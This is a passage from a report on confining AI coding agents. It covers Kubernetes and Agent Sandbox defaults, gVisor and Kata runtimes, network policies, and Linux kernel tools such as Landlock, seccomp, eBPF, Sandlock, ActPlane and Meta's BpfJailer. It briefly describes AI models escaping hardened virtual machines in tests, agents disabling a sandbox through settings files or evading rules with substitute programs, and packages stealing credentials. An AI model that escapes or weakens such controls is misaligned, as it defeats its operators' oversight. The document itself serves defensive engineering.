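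Kubernetes adopted a reduced form of OpenShift's pod controls. It offers seccomp as an option but has not followed Red Hat in turning it on. Google's and Amazon's managed Kubernetes services seem to have passed more of the loose settings on to users, judging by CIS checklists that the security company Trend Micro reproduces. The checklist for Google's service describes containers as unconfined by default, which Trend Micro attributes to "historical reasons". Amazon's service has no network policies by default, according to Trend Micro, which tells operators to check that every namespace has at least one.

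### What a conformance certificate covers

CNCF uses its control of the Kubernetes trademark to make vendors pass a conformance test before they market a product as certified Kubernetes. More than 100 distributions and platforms have passed, according to CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025). Customers want their applications to work on different providers' clusters, so products without the certification are harder to sell.

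The test mainly checks whether standard features behave the same everywhere, and it does not require Pod Security Admission. In discussing possible extensions, KEP-2579 raised the concern that a cluster enforcing "baseline" or "restricted" might fail because some tests needed privileges those levels don't allow. It proposed that strict clusters should be able to pass, which might take separate versions of the certificate.

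In November 2025 CNCF added a second certificate, for platforms that run AI, which is open only to vendors that already hold the first. The number of certified platforms had grown from 18 to 31 by March 2026, according to CNCF (2026). The vendor fills in a checklist and links to public evidence for each answer, and CNCF reviews it, usually within ten business days. The certificate lasts a year. CNCF's *Kubernetes AI Conformance* describes the process as self-assessment, with automated tests planned for 2026.

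The checklist includes security. FAUN.dev's *CNCF Launches Certified Kubernetes AI Conformance Program at KubeCon* (2025) lists "secure accelerator access" as a requirement. This protects the accelerators (chips such as graphics processors) that applications share, but it does not confine an agent's code or limit its network connections.

CNCF's March announcement promised that certified platforms would give agents a safe space "without the chance of escaping their assigned limits". No sandbox can guarantee that. The three new requirements CNCF listed were about other things: fast communication between pods, routing requests to models, and splitting a model's work across machines. Slides from the Kubernetes group that runs the certification program give the plan for version 1.37 as "agents?". CNCF also planned standards for later in 2026 that would focus on "enhanced sandboxing".

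Anyone can propose a requirement for agent isolation by opening a GitHub issue, and the group decides whether to accept it and eventually make it mandatory. Its leaders include employees of Google, Microsoft and Red Hat, which all sell Kubernetes platforms. They know what is feasible, but they would be setting requirements for their own employers.

The trademark also gives CNCF little influence over companies with nothing to certify. TechTarget's *CNCF Kubernetes AI program faces scrutiny from IT analysts* reports that analysts at the launch asked why Nvidia was not more prominent, and CNCF's chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, answered that Nvidia had no Kubernetes service like the certified ones. CNCF has just as little influence over a bank or a student who installs Kubernetes without buying it from a vendor. Even on a certified platform, customers would have to turn on a sandbox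 themselves if the rule only required vendors to offer one and did not make it the default for new clusters.

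## Kubernetes Agent Sandbox and its default settings

Agent Sandbox is the Kubernetes community's project for running AI agents. It started in 2025 with no users, so strict defaults could not break existing applications, and its developers had more freedom than the people who tried to turn on the seccomp filter. They restricted network access by default, but users still have to turn on sandbox isolation themselves.

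### From a Google launch to version 1.0

Google launched Agent Sandbox in November 2025 at KubeCon, the main Kubernetes conference. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) describes it as a formal subproject of SIG Apps, the Kubernetes group responsible for running applications. The code is in a Kubernetes repository, under the usual review rules.

Google's main argument was that agents need isolated environments that can be created quickly. An agent works in many short steps, such as checking a file or running a calculation, and Google wants each step to run in its own environment. If creating that environment takes too long, the agent stalls. In its introduction to the project, Kubernetes adds that its existing objects suit web servers better than agents. A web server usually runs as many interchangeable copies, whereas an agent is a single long-running program with its own files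 and may sit idle for hours. A company could combine three kinds of existing objects for each agent, but this becomes very hard to manage for many agents.

Agent Sandbox 0.1.1 came out in February 2026, and the project had reached 0.4.3 by May 1, according to *Agent Sandbox updates* (2026), an announcement by Kuo, one of the project's developers. The developers moved the interface from alpha to beta in the release candidate for 0.5. They told testers to use a clean cluster because the software could not yet convert existing objects. The documentation now gives instructions for installing version 1.0.2.

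Agent Sandbox is still an add-on. A new Kubernetes cluster does not include it, so its defaults do not apply to agents running in ordinary pods.

### How the four objects work

A Kubernetes user describes an object, and a program called a controller creates what the description specifies. Agent Sandbox adds four kinds of object. The main one, the Sandbox, describes a single pod with a stable network name and optional storage that survives restarts. The controller can pause the pod, resume it, or delete it at a scheduled time. For the coding agent, this pod would hold the repository and run the tests.

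The other three objects let a company prepare sandboxes in advance:

1. A platform team writes a SandboxTemplate, a reusable blueprint that can set the container's program, memory, isolation and network rules.
2. The team also creates a SandboxWarmPool, which uses the template to keep several sandboxes running before anyone needs them. Starting a new pod takes about a second, which is long enough to interrupt someone who is waiting for an agent.
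3. When a developer asks for a test to be fixed, the harness submits a SandboxClaim. The controller assigns it a sandbox from the pool and starts a replacement.
4. The harness runs its commands in that sandbox. When it deletes the claim, Kubernetes deletes the sandbox and its pod too.

This arrangement lets a security team make its decisions once, in the template, for every developer who submits a claim. But users can also create a Sandbox directly, without a template, so a company that relies on its template has to deny developers permission to do that.

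None of the four objects isolates code on its own. Agent Sandbox's *Overview* calls the project a "sandbox orchestrator" that leaves low-level isolation to a separate program, the runtime. The user selects a runtime in the `runtimeClassName` field. If the field is empty, the cluster uses its default runtime, which normally runs ordinary containers that share the machine's kernel.

### gVisor and Kata Containers

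The documentation lists two stronger runtimes as options, gVisor and Kata Containers. If a coding agent in an ordinary container installs a package containing a malicious script, the script's system calls go straight to the machine's kernel.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the machine. This kernel is a normal program that Google wrote to imitate Linux. When the script asks to open a file, gVisor receives the request and handles it, making only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the real kernel that is reachable from gVisor's restricted position.

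Kata Containers runs each sandbox in a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel must also break through the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines from the hardware. Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts Kata, quotes a panelist named Kaiser arguing for separate kernels: "If it's shared, it's vulnerable". A separate kernel doesn't guarantee containment, since OpenAI's models have found ways out of hardened virtual machines in the company's tests.

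gVisor's main cost is speed. Perot and Chen (2026), in *gVisor is being donated to CNCF*, report that some programs that read and write a lot of data run slower under it. Google and some other companies reduce this problem with their own changes to the Linux kernel. The gVisor developers offered such changes to the kernel's maintainers, who refused them, according to Perot and Chen, because Google wholly owned gVisor. This is the gVisor side's account, and kernel maintainers may have had technical objections too. If it is right, Google's ownership of one open-source project kept a safeguard slower for everyone else.

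Kata's drawbacks mostly concern hardware. Each sandbox needs memory for a whole virtual machine and takes longer to start. Cloud machines are usually virtual machines already, so they have to support nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another), which cheaper machine types often don't. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* recommends Kata for highly untrusted code and for clusters that several customers share. With either runtime, developers can't use the usual Kubernetes command to connect to a pod from their laptops and have to go through a separate router.

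Perot and Chen argue that gVisor has proved as secure in practice as virtual machines, but that auditors often treat virtualization as the only sign of real isolation. They work on gVisor, so their comparison is not neutral. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both use gVisor, which suggests that companies with a lot to lose consider it strong enough for at least some of their work.

### What a malicious package could reach

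The project publishes a threat model covering its trust boundaries and mitigations. Its documentation describes the code inside a sandbox as untrusted and the runtime and network policy as the boundary around it, but an operator can leave out either part of that boundary.

The effect is clearest when the same malicious package runs in three configurations from the documentation. The first is the getting-started example, which specifies little more than a container image. The second adds one line that selects gVisor. The third must also pass an optional admission policy, a set of rules that the cluster checks before accepting an object. The comparison assumes that a user creates the sandbox directly and that neither the operator nor the cloud provider has added network rules.

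| What the package tries to reach | Getting-started example | With gVisor | With gVisor and the admission policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel | Direct system calls | Only through gVisor | Only through gVisor, and without root rights |
| Cluster credentials | Can read the pod's token | Can read the pod's token | No token in the pod |
| Cloud metadata | Reachable | Reachable | Probably still reachable |
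| Open internet | Reachable | Reachable | Reachable |

In the getting-started example, the package runs under about the same restrictions as in any other pod. No seccomp filter applies unless the administrator has turned one on for the whole machine. Kubernetes also normally puts a token in each pod that lets programs log in to the cluster. The standard token often allows very little, but the package gets whatever rights an operator has attached to the token. A cloud machine can also get information about itself from the cloud metadata server, at the fixed address 169.254.169.254, and the reply may include credentials for the customer's cloud account.

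Adding gVisor makes an attack on the kernel much harder but does not affect the other three rows. The package is still allowed to read the token, which is an ordinary file, and gVisor does not block connections that the network allows. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor* puts this configuration under an "Optional" heading and says that users with untrusted workloads "may want to" add isolation. This wording is weak for a project that lists running untrusted code written by a model among its uses. There are practical reasons to leave gVisor out, since the getting-started example has to work on any cluster and many clusters do not have it. If an operator selects it on one of those clusters, Kubernetes will not run the pod, so the operator will learn that gVisor is missing.

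The admission policy closes the most gaps. Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* lists its rules and the attack that each should prevent. Every sandbox has to use gVisor and run without root rights or the special privileges that Linux can grant to programs. It may not have a cluster token or use the host machine's network or folders. It also needs limits on processor time and memory, so that one faulty agent can't use up what the others need. The rules also cover the helper containers that run before the main one, since an attacker might otherwise hide a privileged container among them. The project's developers test the policy with 18 sandboxes, 17 of which each break one rule.

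Under this policy, the cluster rejects the getting-started example. The developers call the result "secure by default", but an administrator has to install the policy and bind it to the cluster, so few people are likely to have it without looking for it. Its rules apply only to Sandbox objects, so anyone allowed to create ordinary pods can avoid them. If a claim leads to a forbidden sandbox, the error appears in the controller's log, which the developer who made the claim may never check.

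The documentation is inconsistent about whether a sandbox can reach the metadata server. The policy's developers write that keeping a sandbox off the machine's own network effectively blocks access to the server. The developer who proposed the project's network default assumed that a sandbox without a network policy might still reach it. The second assumption is safer, because a pod with its own network address can often send requests to the metadata server unless a network rule or the cloud provider stops them.

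The policy also does not cover credentials that the operator gives the agent. If the container holds a key for the model service, the malicious package can read it under any of the three configurations and send it to an outside server.

### How the network default changed

Until early 2026, a template without a network policy gave its sandboxes whatever network access the cluster allowed, which in a new cluster is unrestricted. In February, a developer with the username vicentefb responded to issue 263 by proposing a stricter default in pull request 287, *feat: default network policy per SandboxTemplate* (vicentefb, 2026). The developer warned that untrusted code could reach the metadata server and scan other pods in the cluster.

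An early version of the proposed default would have allowed only DNS lookups, so the coding agent could not have downloaded its package from the internet. The later version allows connections to public internet addresses but blocks the ranges that private networks normally use and the one that contains the metadata server. Only the project's router can open connections to the sandbox.

Blocking private addresses also cut sandboxes off from the cluster's DNS server. A reviewer pointed out that agents then couldn't look up any website, and that users might copy a rule allowing everything to get their agents working. Another reviewer was more worried about agents having full access by default, since users who copy such a rule "had to explicitly open the door." vicentefb solved the immediate problem by pointing sandboxes to two public DNS servers, 8.8.8.8 and 1.1.1.1. Agents could then look up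 public websites but not internal services.

The review also dealt with a label mismatch in an earlier version of the code. Kubernetes applies a network policy to pods that carry a certain label, and because of the mismatch, the policy missed sandboxes waiting in warm pools. They would have run without the protection while the policy appeared to be in place. Another reviewer noted that some clusters use unusual address ranges for their pods, which the default would not block. vicentefb left this to administrators, who can write their own policy, and added a note to the documentation.

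One user objected that a shared policy would disrupt a system that controlled internet access separately for each sandbox, and asked for a way to opt out. The developers included one when they shipped the change in version 0.2.1. If an administrator sets `networkPolicyManagement` to "Unmanaged", Agent Sandbox doesn't apply a policy. In the release notes, the developers listed the new default as a breaking change and explained what to do if agents needed internal services.

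Kuo's May announcement confirmed the change, only a few months after the proposal. The seccomp filter is still off by default in Kubernetes. Agent Sandbox could probably change its default more easily because it was still in alpha and its users expected changes. A reviewer asked only that the developers warn them. The same change would be harder now that the project has reached version 1.0.

The new network default applies only to sandboxes made from a template, although the release notes describe it as a baseline for "all sandboxes". The controller creates one policy for each template, so a sandbox that a user creates directly does not get one. Agent Sandbox's *Composing Sandbox with Network Policies* calls the Sandbox object a "low-level primitive" and shows users how to add a policy themselves. A beginner who follows the getting-started example therefore gets neither a strong runtime nor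 the network default.

The default network policy in templates has gaps too. Like any network policy, it works only if the cluster's network plugin enforces it, and it still lets the malicious package upload the company's source code to any public server. An operator needs more software to allow only certain websites. Agent Sandbox's *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* demonstrates this with Cilium, a network plugin that can filter by domain name. One sandbox can copy code from github.com, while a second sandbox with a different identity cannot until the operator adds a rule for it.

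Some projects that run agents on Kubernetes have picked stricter defaults. When kagent, an open-source tool, runs agents on Agent Sandbox, it blocks all outgoing connections except to domains on a list, though the agent can still read any file in its container. METR also blocks outgoing traffic by default in its Kubernetes sandboxes, and it keeps the model credentials in a separate trusted program so the agent has no key to steal. These projects can be stricter because they know what their agents need, while Agent Sandbox's developers have to choose a default for users whose needs they don't know.

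### What clouds and operators decide

Google was first with a managed version of Agent Sandbox, which it previewed on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its managed Kubernetes service, in November 2025. Less than five months later, Google Cloud reported that the number of sandboxes on GKE had grown more than 16-fold, and named LangChain and Lovable as customers. It gave no starting number, so the growth shows interest but not how many agents the sandboxes protect.

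The example admission policy shows Google's influence in two rules specific to GKE. A sandbox must request a machine with Google's gVisor label and be allowed to run on machines that GKE reserves for gVisor. Operators on other clouds have to rewrite these rules, or the cluster will reject every sandbox without Google's settings. The policy also rejects sandboxes that use Kata, because it accepts only the runtime name "gvisor".

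Agent Sandbox's example for Azure, *Kata-Isolated Per-Owner Agent Warm Pool on AKS*, instead uses Kata to give each user an agent in a separate virtual machine on Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service. The operator must create a group of machines that can run Kata, using Microsoft's own Linux distribution and a machine type that supports nested virtualization, and choose a network plugin that enforces network policies.

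Even operators who follow every step get weaker network limits than the project's default in one respect, because the example replaces the default policy with its own. That policy allows agents to make outgoing connections only on the ports for DNS and HTTPS, but to any address. The cluster's control interface commonly uses the HTTPS port too, so the policy may not keep agents away from it, although the guide claims it does. The model service's key is also inside the agent's container, where a malicious package could read it. The guide's public router accepts requests from anyone, but the guide does warn operators not to use this setting outside a temporary demonstration.

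Red Hat sells a build of Agent Sandbox that leaves the choice of runtime to the customer. An administrator can turn on Kata by setting one field in the template, and developers don't have to change how they work (Red Hat, 2026). So a single administrator can protect a whole company, or leave it unprotected, without its developers noticing.

Amazon is working on the same problem. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security Boundary* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) links Amazon's new product to the rise of AI agents. gVisor is harder to buy. Perot and Chen count only Google, DigitalOcean and Modal as direct sellers of general-purpose computing protected by it, although many customers install it themselves on other clouds. They suspect rival clouds were reluctant to depend on a project that Google controlled.

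Google is therefore donating gVisor to CNCF, which accepted it in September 2026. Maintainers from outside Google will be able to merge changes, and a system of voting by organization, to be introduced later, should prevent Google from deciding alone. Ant Group, Modal and Tines have committed to providing maintainers. If the donation works as Perot and Chen hope, the kernel's maintainers may reconsider the changes they rejected, and more cloud providers may offer gVisor ready to use. Smaller customers would benefit most, because they can rarely afford to adapt gVisor themselves.

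Responsibility for a sandbox failure depends on the cause. The Agent Sandbox maintainers can fix a controller that skips a network policy, and the gVisor or Kata developers can fix an escape from their runtime. A missing runtime or an ignored network rule is usually the operator's responsibility. A company that wants someone to be contractually responsible has to buy a managed service and check its terms.

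### Agent Substrate and the limits of sandboxing

Google has since built a second project, Agent Substrate. *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF* (Bradstock, 2026) announced on November 5 that Agent Substrate had reached version 1.0 and was generally available on GKE. Google donated it to CNCF at the same time as gVisor. CNCF (2026) lists it among its new projects at CNCF Sandbox level, the entry tier for experimental software, although Google already sells it to customers.

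The project responds to the number of agents that companies want to run. In *Google retools Kubernetes for agentic workloads* (Faye, 2026), the Google engineering director Jago Macleod says the constant churn of agents is "really not what we built Kubernetes for at all". Agent Sandbox gives each active agent its own pod, whereas Agent Substrate separates the agent from the pod. When an agent is waiting for a model or a person, Agent Substrate saves the agent's state, frees the memory and processor, and later restores the agent in any available worker pod.

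Agent Substrate also has stricter defaults. Benjamin Elder, a Google engineer, said in an interview that an agent can reach only what its operator has explicitly granted (Anthony, 2026, *Agent sandboxing*). All traffic passes through a layer outside the sandbox that checks the agent's identity and the operator's policy. The agent never receives passwords, because this layer adds them to the requests that the policy allows. A malicious package could still misuse a connection the agent is allowed to make, but it could not steal the password and use it elsewhere.

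CNCF hosts a third project in this area, OpenKruise Agents, which manages agent sandboxes from creation to deletion, according to CNCF's *OpenKruise Agents v0.6.0* (2026). It is part of OpenKruise, an older project for automating applications on Kubernetes. CNCF does not pick one project as the standard, so an operator has to compare the defaults of all three.

A post that CNCF published before the donation argues, mainly on grounds of cost, that sandboxing agents is "necessary, but not sufficient." Many agents are needed only occasionally, so keeping a sandbox running for each one wastes resources, while constantly creating and deleting sandboxes causes delays. The author, who works on kagent, moved six agents to Agent Substrate, where they could share one worker pod as long as no two ran at once.

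Cost matters for safety because operators under pressure to save money may drop a safeguard that is expensive to run. But six agents in one person's setup are weak evidence for a system meant to run thousands. Sharing a worker also creates a risk that separate pods avoid, because an agent could read the previous agent's files if the software hasn't removed everything that agent left behind.

Ibryam's point that an agent can do harm without leaving its sandbox is the stronger case against relying on a sandbox alone. CNCF's *Isolation. Security. Scale* (2026) argues that agents also need policy enforcement to keep them to their intended tasks. Agent Sandbox gives each agent a stable network name, but the name does not prove which developer the agent is working for. The project's developers say they are still exploring identities that combine the user and the sandbox.

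Recovery has a similar limit. An operator can pause or delete a sandbox, and on GKE can save and restore its state, but none of this reverses what the agent has done elsewhere. In *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run, But Not a Way to Recover*, Fussell (2026) warns that an agent may repeat an action after a restart. If the coding agent submits its fix and crashes before recording that it has done so, the restored agent may submit the fix again. A duplicate code change is easy to close, but an agent that pays invoices could pay the same invoice twice. To prevent this, Fussell recommends durable execution, in which software records each completed step outside the agent so that a restarted agent can continue from the last one.

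## The Linux kernel's sandboxing tools and who turns them on

The Linux kernel enforces the limits on ordinary containers, and it can also restrict an agent on a developer's laptop, which usually doesn't run Kubernetes. The kernel's developers have built several tools for this, and they leave others to write the rules and turn the tools on.

### Tools without rules

This habit is at least 25 years old. In March 2001 the US National Security Agency presented SELinux, its security system for Linux, to a meeting of kernel developers. Several other groups had their own systems, and each maintained a separately modified kernel. Torvalds responded by describing a general framework that he would consider accepting, as Smalley, Fraser and Vance recount in *Linux Security Modules*. The framework adds hooks, points where the kernel consults a security module before an operation such as opening a file.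 The author of each module decides what to allow, and the paper says the framework by itself "does not provide any additional security". It became part of the official kernel in December 2003.

Seccomp filters system calls in the Linux kernel, and Kubernetes leaves it off by default. "System call filtering isn't a sandbox," according to the kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. Kernel developers offer seccomp as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

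Landlock is one of the kernel's newer security modules. Its maintainer, Mickaël Salaün, points out in his 2024 article *Landlock* that the kernel can't rely on any assumptions about what a file contains or how people use it. A rule such as "keep the agent out of the customer database" therefore has to come from someone who knows where the database is.

### How seccomp, Landlock and eBPF work

A program that uses seccomp gives the kernel a small filter. Whenever the program makes a system call, the kernel runs the filter on the call's number and arguments. Depending on the result, the kernel carries out the call, logs it and carries it out, returns an error or ends the program. The filter also applies to any programs the original one starts.

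A seccomp filter can stop a program from opening files altogether, but it can't allow the project's source code while blocking the password file. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. This limit is deliberate, because if the filter could read the name, another part of the program might change it after the check and before the kernel used it.

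Landlock can make this distinction because it works on files and folders instead of system calls. A program specifies which actions the kernel should block and where it should still allow them. The kernel then applies these limits to the program and to everything it starts afterward. Once the limits are in place, "only adding more restrictions is allowed", according to Salaün's developer guide, *Landlock* (2026). A program can add more sets of rules, up to 16 in total, and the kernel permits an action only if every set allows it.

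A program doesn't need administrator rights to use Landlock, because Landlock only lets it reduce its own powers. But it must give up the ability to gain new powers by launching a privileged program. Otherwise it could launch one under restrictions that program wasn't designed for, and perhaps cause it to do harm.

eBPF is a way to load small programs into a running kernel, which checks them before it accepts them. Some of these programs can attach to the security hooks. When any program on the machine tries to open a file, for example, the attached code runs and can refuse. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, privileged users load these rules to set policy for the whole system. An eBPF rule can therefore cover an agent whose developer never thought about sandboxing.

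Salaün originally built Landlock on eBPF too. He dropped eBPF in 2020 because attackers can use eBPF programs against the kernel, which makes it too dangerous to open to ordinary users. Landlock's fixed set of rules is less flexible, but any program may use it.

### A Landlock ruleset for a coding agent

Suppose a developer wants the coding agent to write to its project folder and nowhere else. The harness can arrange this each time the agent runs a command:

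1. The harness starts a new process for the command and asks the kernel which version of Landlock it supports, since older versions can restrict fewer actions.
2. The process creates a ruleset that lists the actions to control: writing to files, shortening them, creating them, deleting them and moving them between folders. From the moment the ruleset applies, the kernel will refuse all of these unless a rule allows them.
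3. The process adds one rule that allows these actions inside the project folder. In practice it would usually add a temporary folder as well, because compilers and test tools need one.
4. The process gives up the ability to gain new powers, applies the ruleset to itself, and runs the agent's command.

Landlock restricts only the actions that the process lists. Salaün designed it this way so that a kernel update can't make an existing sandbox stricter and break the application inside. Developers choose each new restriction themselves, after testing it. Kubernetes maintainers also worried that changing their defaults would break existing applications.

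If the agent installs a package with a malicious script, the script runs under the developer's account and is restricted by this ruleset, but it can still do a lot.

| What the script tries | Result | What else would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a line to the developer's shell settings | Blocked | Nothing more needed |
| Move an outside file into the project and edit it there | Blocked | Nothing more needed |
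| Read the developer's SSH key | Allowed | A ruleset that also controls reading |
| Upload the source code to a public server | Allowed | A network rule outside Landlock |
| Make the SSH key readable by every user of the machine | Allowed | A seccomp filter on changes to file permissions |
| Delete everything in the project | Allowed | A backup or a disposable copy |
| Ask an unrestricted program to write a file elsewhere | Allowed if that program accepts such requests | Landlock's newer limits on connections between local programs |

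Controlling reads would also be sensible, but the harness would then have to list every folder that the agent's tools need. Controlling network access is harder because Landlock can limit connections by port number but not by address, and nearly every website uses the same port for encrypted traffic. If the agent can reach the package registry on that port, it can reach an attacker's server too. Salaün explains that the kernel isn't a good place for rules about server names because a program outside the kernel turns those names into addresses.

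The ruleset also doesn't cover files that were opened before the ruleset took effect. If the harness passes the command an open log file, the script can write to it.

Salaün describes a less obvious problem. A sandboxed program may be able to change a settings file that affects its next run. If the harness keeps its settings in the project folder, the program could switch off the sandbox for the next session. The kernel can't warn about this because it doesn't distinguish settings files from other files.

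### Which distributions and agents turn them on

Landlock has been part of Linux since version 5.13 in 2021, but anyone who builds a kernel can leave it out or leave it inactive at startup. Salaün writes that it was fairly easy to ask distributions to include Landlock and harder to get them to activate it. Most container software also blocked Landlock, because it was already using seccomp to block system calls it didn't recognize, including the three that Landlock needs. Docker and several similar programs now allow those calls.

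Landlock's *Integrations*, a list on the project's website, shows it enabled by default in Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, Arch Linux, Alpine Linux and Amazon Linux, among others. Red Hat Enterprise Linux has enabled it by default since version 9.6. "Enabled" means that programs can use Landlock. It doesn't restrict an agent until the harness applies a ruleset, so the harness developer's default matters more than the distribution's.

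The available features also differ. Red Hat's entry lists features up to Landlock version 5, while the newest documentation describes version 12, which can also limit UDP traffic and special privileges. Salaün recommends that applications use whatever the kernel supports and continue without the rest. This protects more people than not starting when a feature is missing, but the same harness may give weaker protection on one company's servers than on another's.

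OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox on by default. In November 2025, it used Landlock on Linux to restrict file writes and seccomp to block network access (Willison, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI switched to bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a program its own view of the file system, much as a container does (OpenAI, *codex-linux-sandbox*, 2026). Codex still uses seccomp to filter network access, and users can still select the older Landlock option. OpenAI asks Linux users to install bubblewrap first, but Codex includes a copy in case it's missing.

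Anthropic's Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux, but the user has to turn the sandbox on with a command or a setting. The sandbox's seccomp filter is optional. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. A company can change a setting so that Claude Code blocks those commands instead. The sandbox covers only the agent's shell commands. Anthropic tells users who also want to confine built-in tools and MCP servers to run all of Claude Code in a container or a similar boundary.

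Developers who never open the settings are therefore better protected with Codex. Anthropic probably wants Claude Code to keep working on machines that lack the necessary software, but a user can easily miss a warning. If an agent then deletes the wrong folder, the kernel developers can't fix the problem, because nobody turned on the kernel's sandboxing. Anthropic chose that default, which the operator could have changed.

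The Landlock project lists Nvidia's OpenShell, a sandboxing tool for agents, among the software that uses Landlock. For Google's Gemini CLI, it lists only a proposed change that Google hasn't accepted yet.

### Sandlock: a sandbox for each command

A harness developer who wants more than file rules has to combine several kernel tools. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source program that does this without administrator rights. Cong Wang is a longtime kernel contributor whose company, Multikernel Technologies, develops Sandlock.

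Wang and Zheng separate rules by when they can be decided. If a rule can be decided before a command starts, such as which folders the command may write to, Sandlock gives it to Landlock or seccomp and the kernel enforces it alone. If the decision depends on what the command does, seccomp pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox. This lets Sandlock restrict addresses as well as ports. When the coding agent's installer tries to connect to the package registry, the supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy against a list and uses it to make the connection itself, so the installer can't swap in a different address after the check.

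The supervisor can also tighten the rules while a task runs. The agent might need the registry during installation but not during the test, so the harness can cut off the network when the test program starts. Sandlock can hold back file changes until the harness accepts or discards them, which would let the developer recover a deleted folder. It can't take back anything the agent has already sent over the network.

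Sandlock adds little overhead. On a machine with a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long overall. Redis, a widely used database, handled about 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, while Docker reached roughly 76% of the normal speed. Sandlock was slower than Docker when the supervisor had to handle every network message, taking 55 microseconds per round trip instead of 20, but that hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for a model to answer.

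The security tests were simpler. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as whether a command could read outside its folders or exceed a limit on the number of processes, and all ten gave the expected result. This confirms that the rules work in ordinary cases, but a skilled attacker would look for unusual ones. Salaün warns in his guide that sandboxes that rely on a supervisor can suffer from timing errors or get the kernel's state wrong. To guard against this, Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to refuse requests it can't check safely.

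Wang and Zheng also note that Sandlock doesn't protect against flaws in the kernel and that its memory limit is meant for accidents rather than deliberate attacks. Sandlock won't start with a Landlock version older than 6, so it would not run on the RHEL 9.6 kernel in Landlock's list. They recommend small virtual machines instead for running hostile code from several customers on one machine.

### ActPlane: rules that an agent writes for itself

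File and network rules can't express everything maintainers want from an agent. Many projects keep a text file of instructions for coding agents, such as "run tests before committing". Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied these files in 64 popular projects. They found 1,361 statements that required or forbade something, and judged that the kernel could enforce 607 of them. The rest mostly concerned the content of files or how the agent should explain itself. Most rules also depended on details the text left out, such as which command runs the tests.

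An agent that has read the project usually knows these details. In ActPlane, the agent translates the instruction into a precise rule, and an eBPF program in the kernel enforces it. For a Go project, the rule might allow `git commit` only if `go test` has succeeded since the last change to a source file. The kernel tracks this with labels that it attaches to programs and files and passes between them. For instance, a program that reads a file of passwords gets a label, and so do the programs it starts. If one of them tries to contact an outside server, a rule on that label can block the connection.

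ActPlane loads its enforcement code and the most important rules with administrator rights before the agent starts. The agent can then add rules for itself and for any agents it starts, but it can't remove or weaken rules set at a higher level. If an attacker takes over the agent and makes it write useless rules, the operator's rules still apply.

A rule can block an action, end the program that broke the rule, or only send the agent a reminder. ActPlane also tells the agent why an action was blocked, for example because it must run the tests first. For the main experiment, an AI model wrote 190 short scenarios, some of which broke a rule and some of which only came close to breaking one. ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of them, compared with 45% to 49% for three systems that check the agent's requests in the harness. Those systems missed nearly every violation the agent had hidden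 inside an innocent-looking script, because they did not monitor what the script did.

The explanations accounted for much of the improvement. With them, agents corrected 97.7% of the violations that ActPlane detected, compared with 31.4% when they received only a general error message and often didn't know what to change. However, ActPlane interfered in 18 of the 76 scenarios where the agent had done nothing wrong, mostly because a rule was too broad. Developers may turn the system off if this happens often.

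A second experiment used 361 workplace tasks designed to lead to harm, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also interfered in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Before each task, another agent read the description and wrote the rules. Stopping harm in this test was probably easier than stopping a prompt injection, because the harmful request often appeared in the description, while a planted instruction would turn up only after the rules were written.

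ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. It can't detect what happens inside a separate service, such as a change to a database, and an agent could avoid a rule about `git` by writing its own version of the program. The ActPlane paper's lead author, Yusheng Zheng, also co-wrote the Sandlock paper, and both sets of results come from people testing their own tools.

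### BpfJailer: a second policy for agents at Meta

Meta uses eBPF rules on a much larger scale. *BpfJailer*, Wisehart's slides for kernel developers, describes a system that runs on most of the company's infrastructure. Meta first built it to confine virtual machines running AI-generated code, and later extended it to AI agents, databases and security certificates.

BpfJailer can apply up to four policies to a program at once. On Meta's development servers, human users get one policy, and agents get that policy plus a second. The second policy has to be fairly loose, because agents need to do most of what developers do and often run old software that wasn't written to run under restrictions. Meta rejected Landlock because it lacked some features and requires each program to restrict itself. With BpfJailer, an administrator can confine a program based on its location on disk, without changing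 its code. On some machines, BpfJailer loads during startup, and even an administrator can't remove it without a reboot.

Few companies could copy this now. Wisehart's team needed 2,000 lines of eBPF code just to work out which file a program was trying to open, and kept running into the kernel's limits on such code. Meta planned to publish the main parts as open source in 2026. Companies that adopt them will still have to write their own policies.

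Wisehart also proposes changing the kernel so that an eBPF program, which can already allow or refuse a request to open a file, could substitute a different file. Meta could then give a confined agent its own certificates without building a separate view of the file system, which he says an agent could learn to escape. This proposal is the closest these projects have come to an agent-specific kernel change. The projects otherwise reuse older work. Salaün began Landlock in 2016 to protect people from compromised applications of any kind, and its newest features are just as general.

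The kernel's sandboxing tools are general-purpose, which is mostly an advantage. An agent that runs a malicious script poses much the same problem as a web browser that opens a malicious page, and a general tool gets more testing because more people use it. Landlock, one of these tools, had about 2,000 lines of code in early 2024 and well over twice as many lines of tests. For agents, the tools mainly lack a way to express intentions, such as what the developer asked for, but the kernel is a poor place to keep that information.

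### One kernel under every rule

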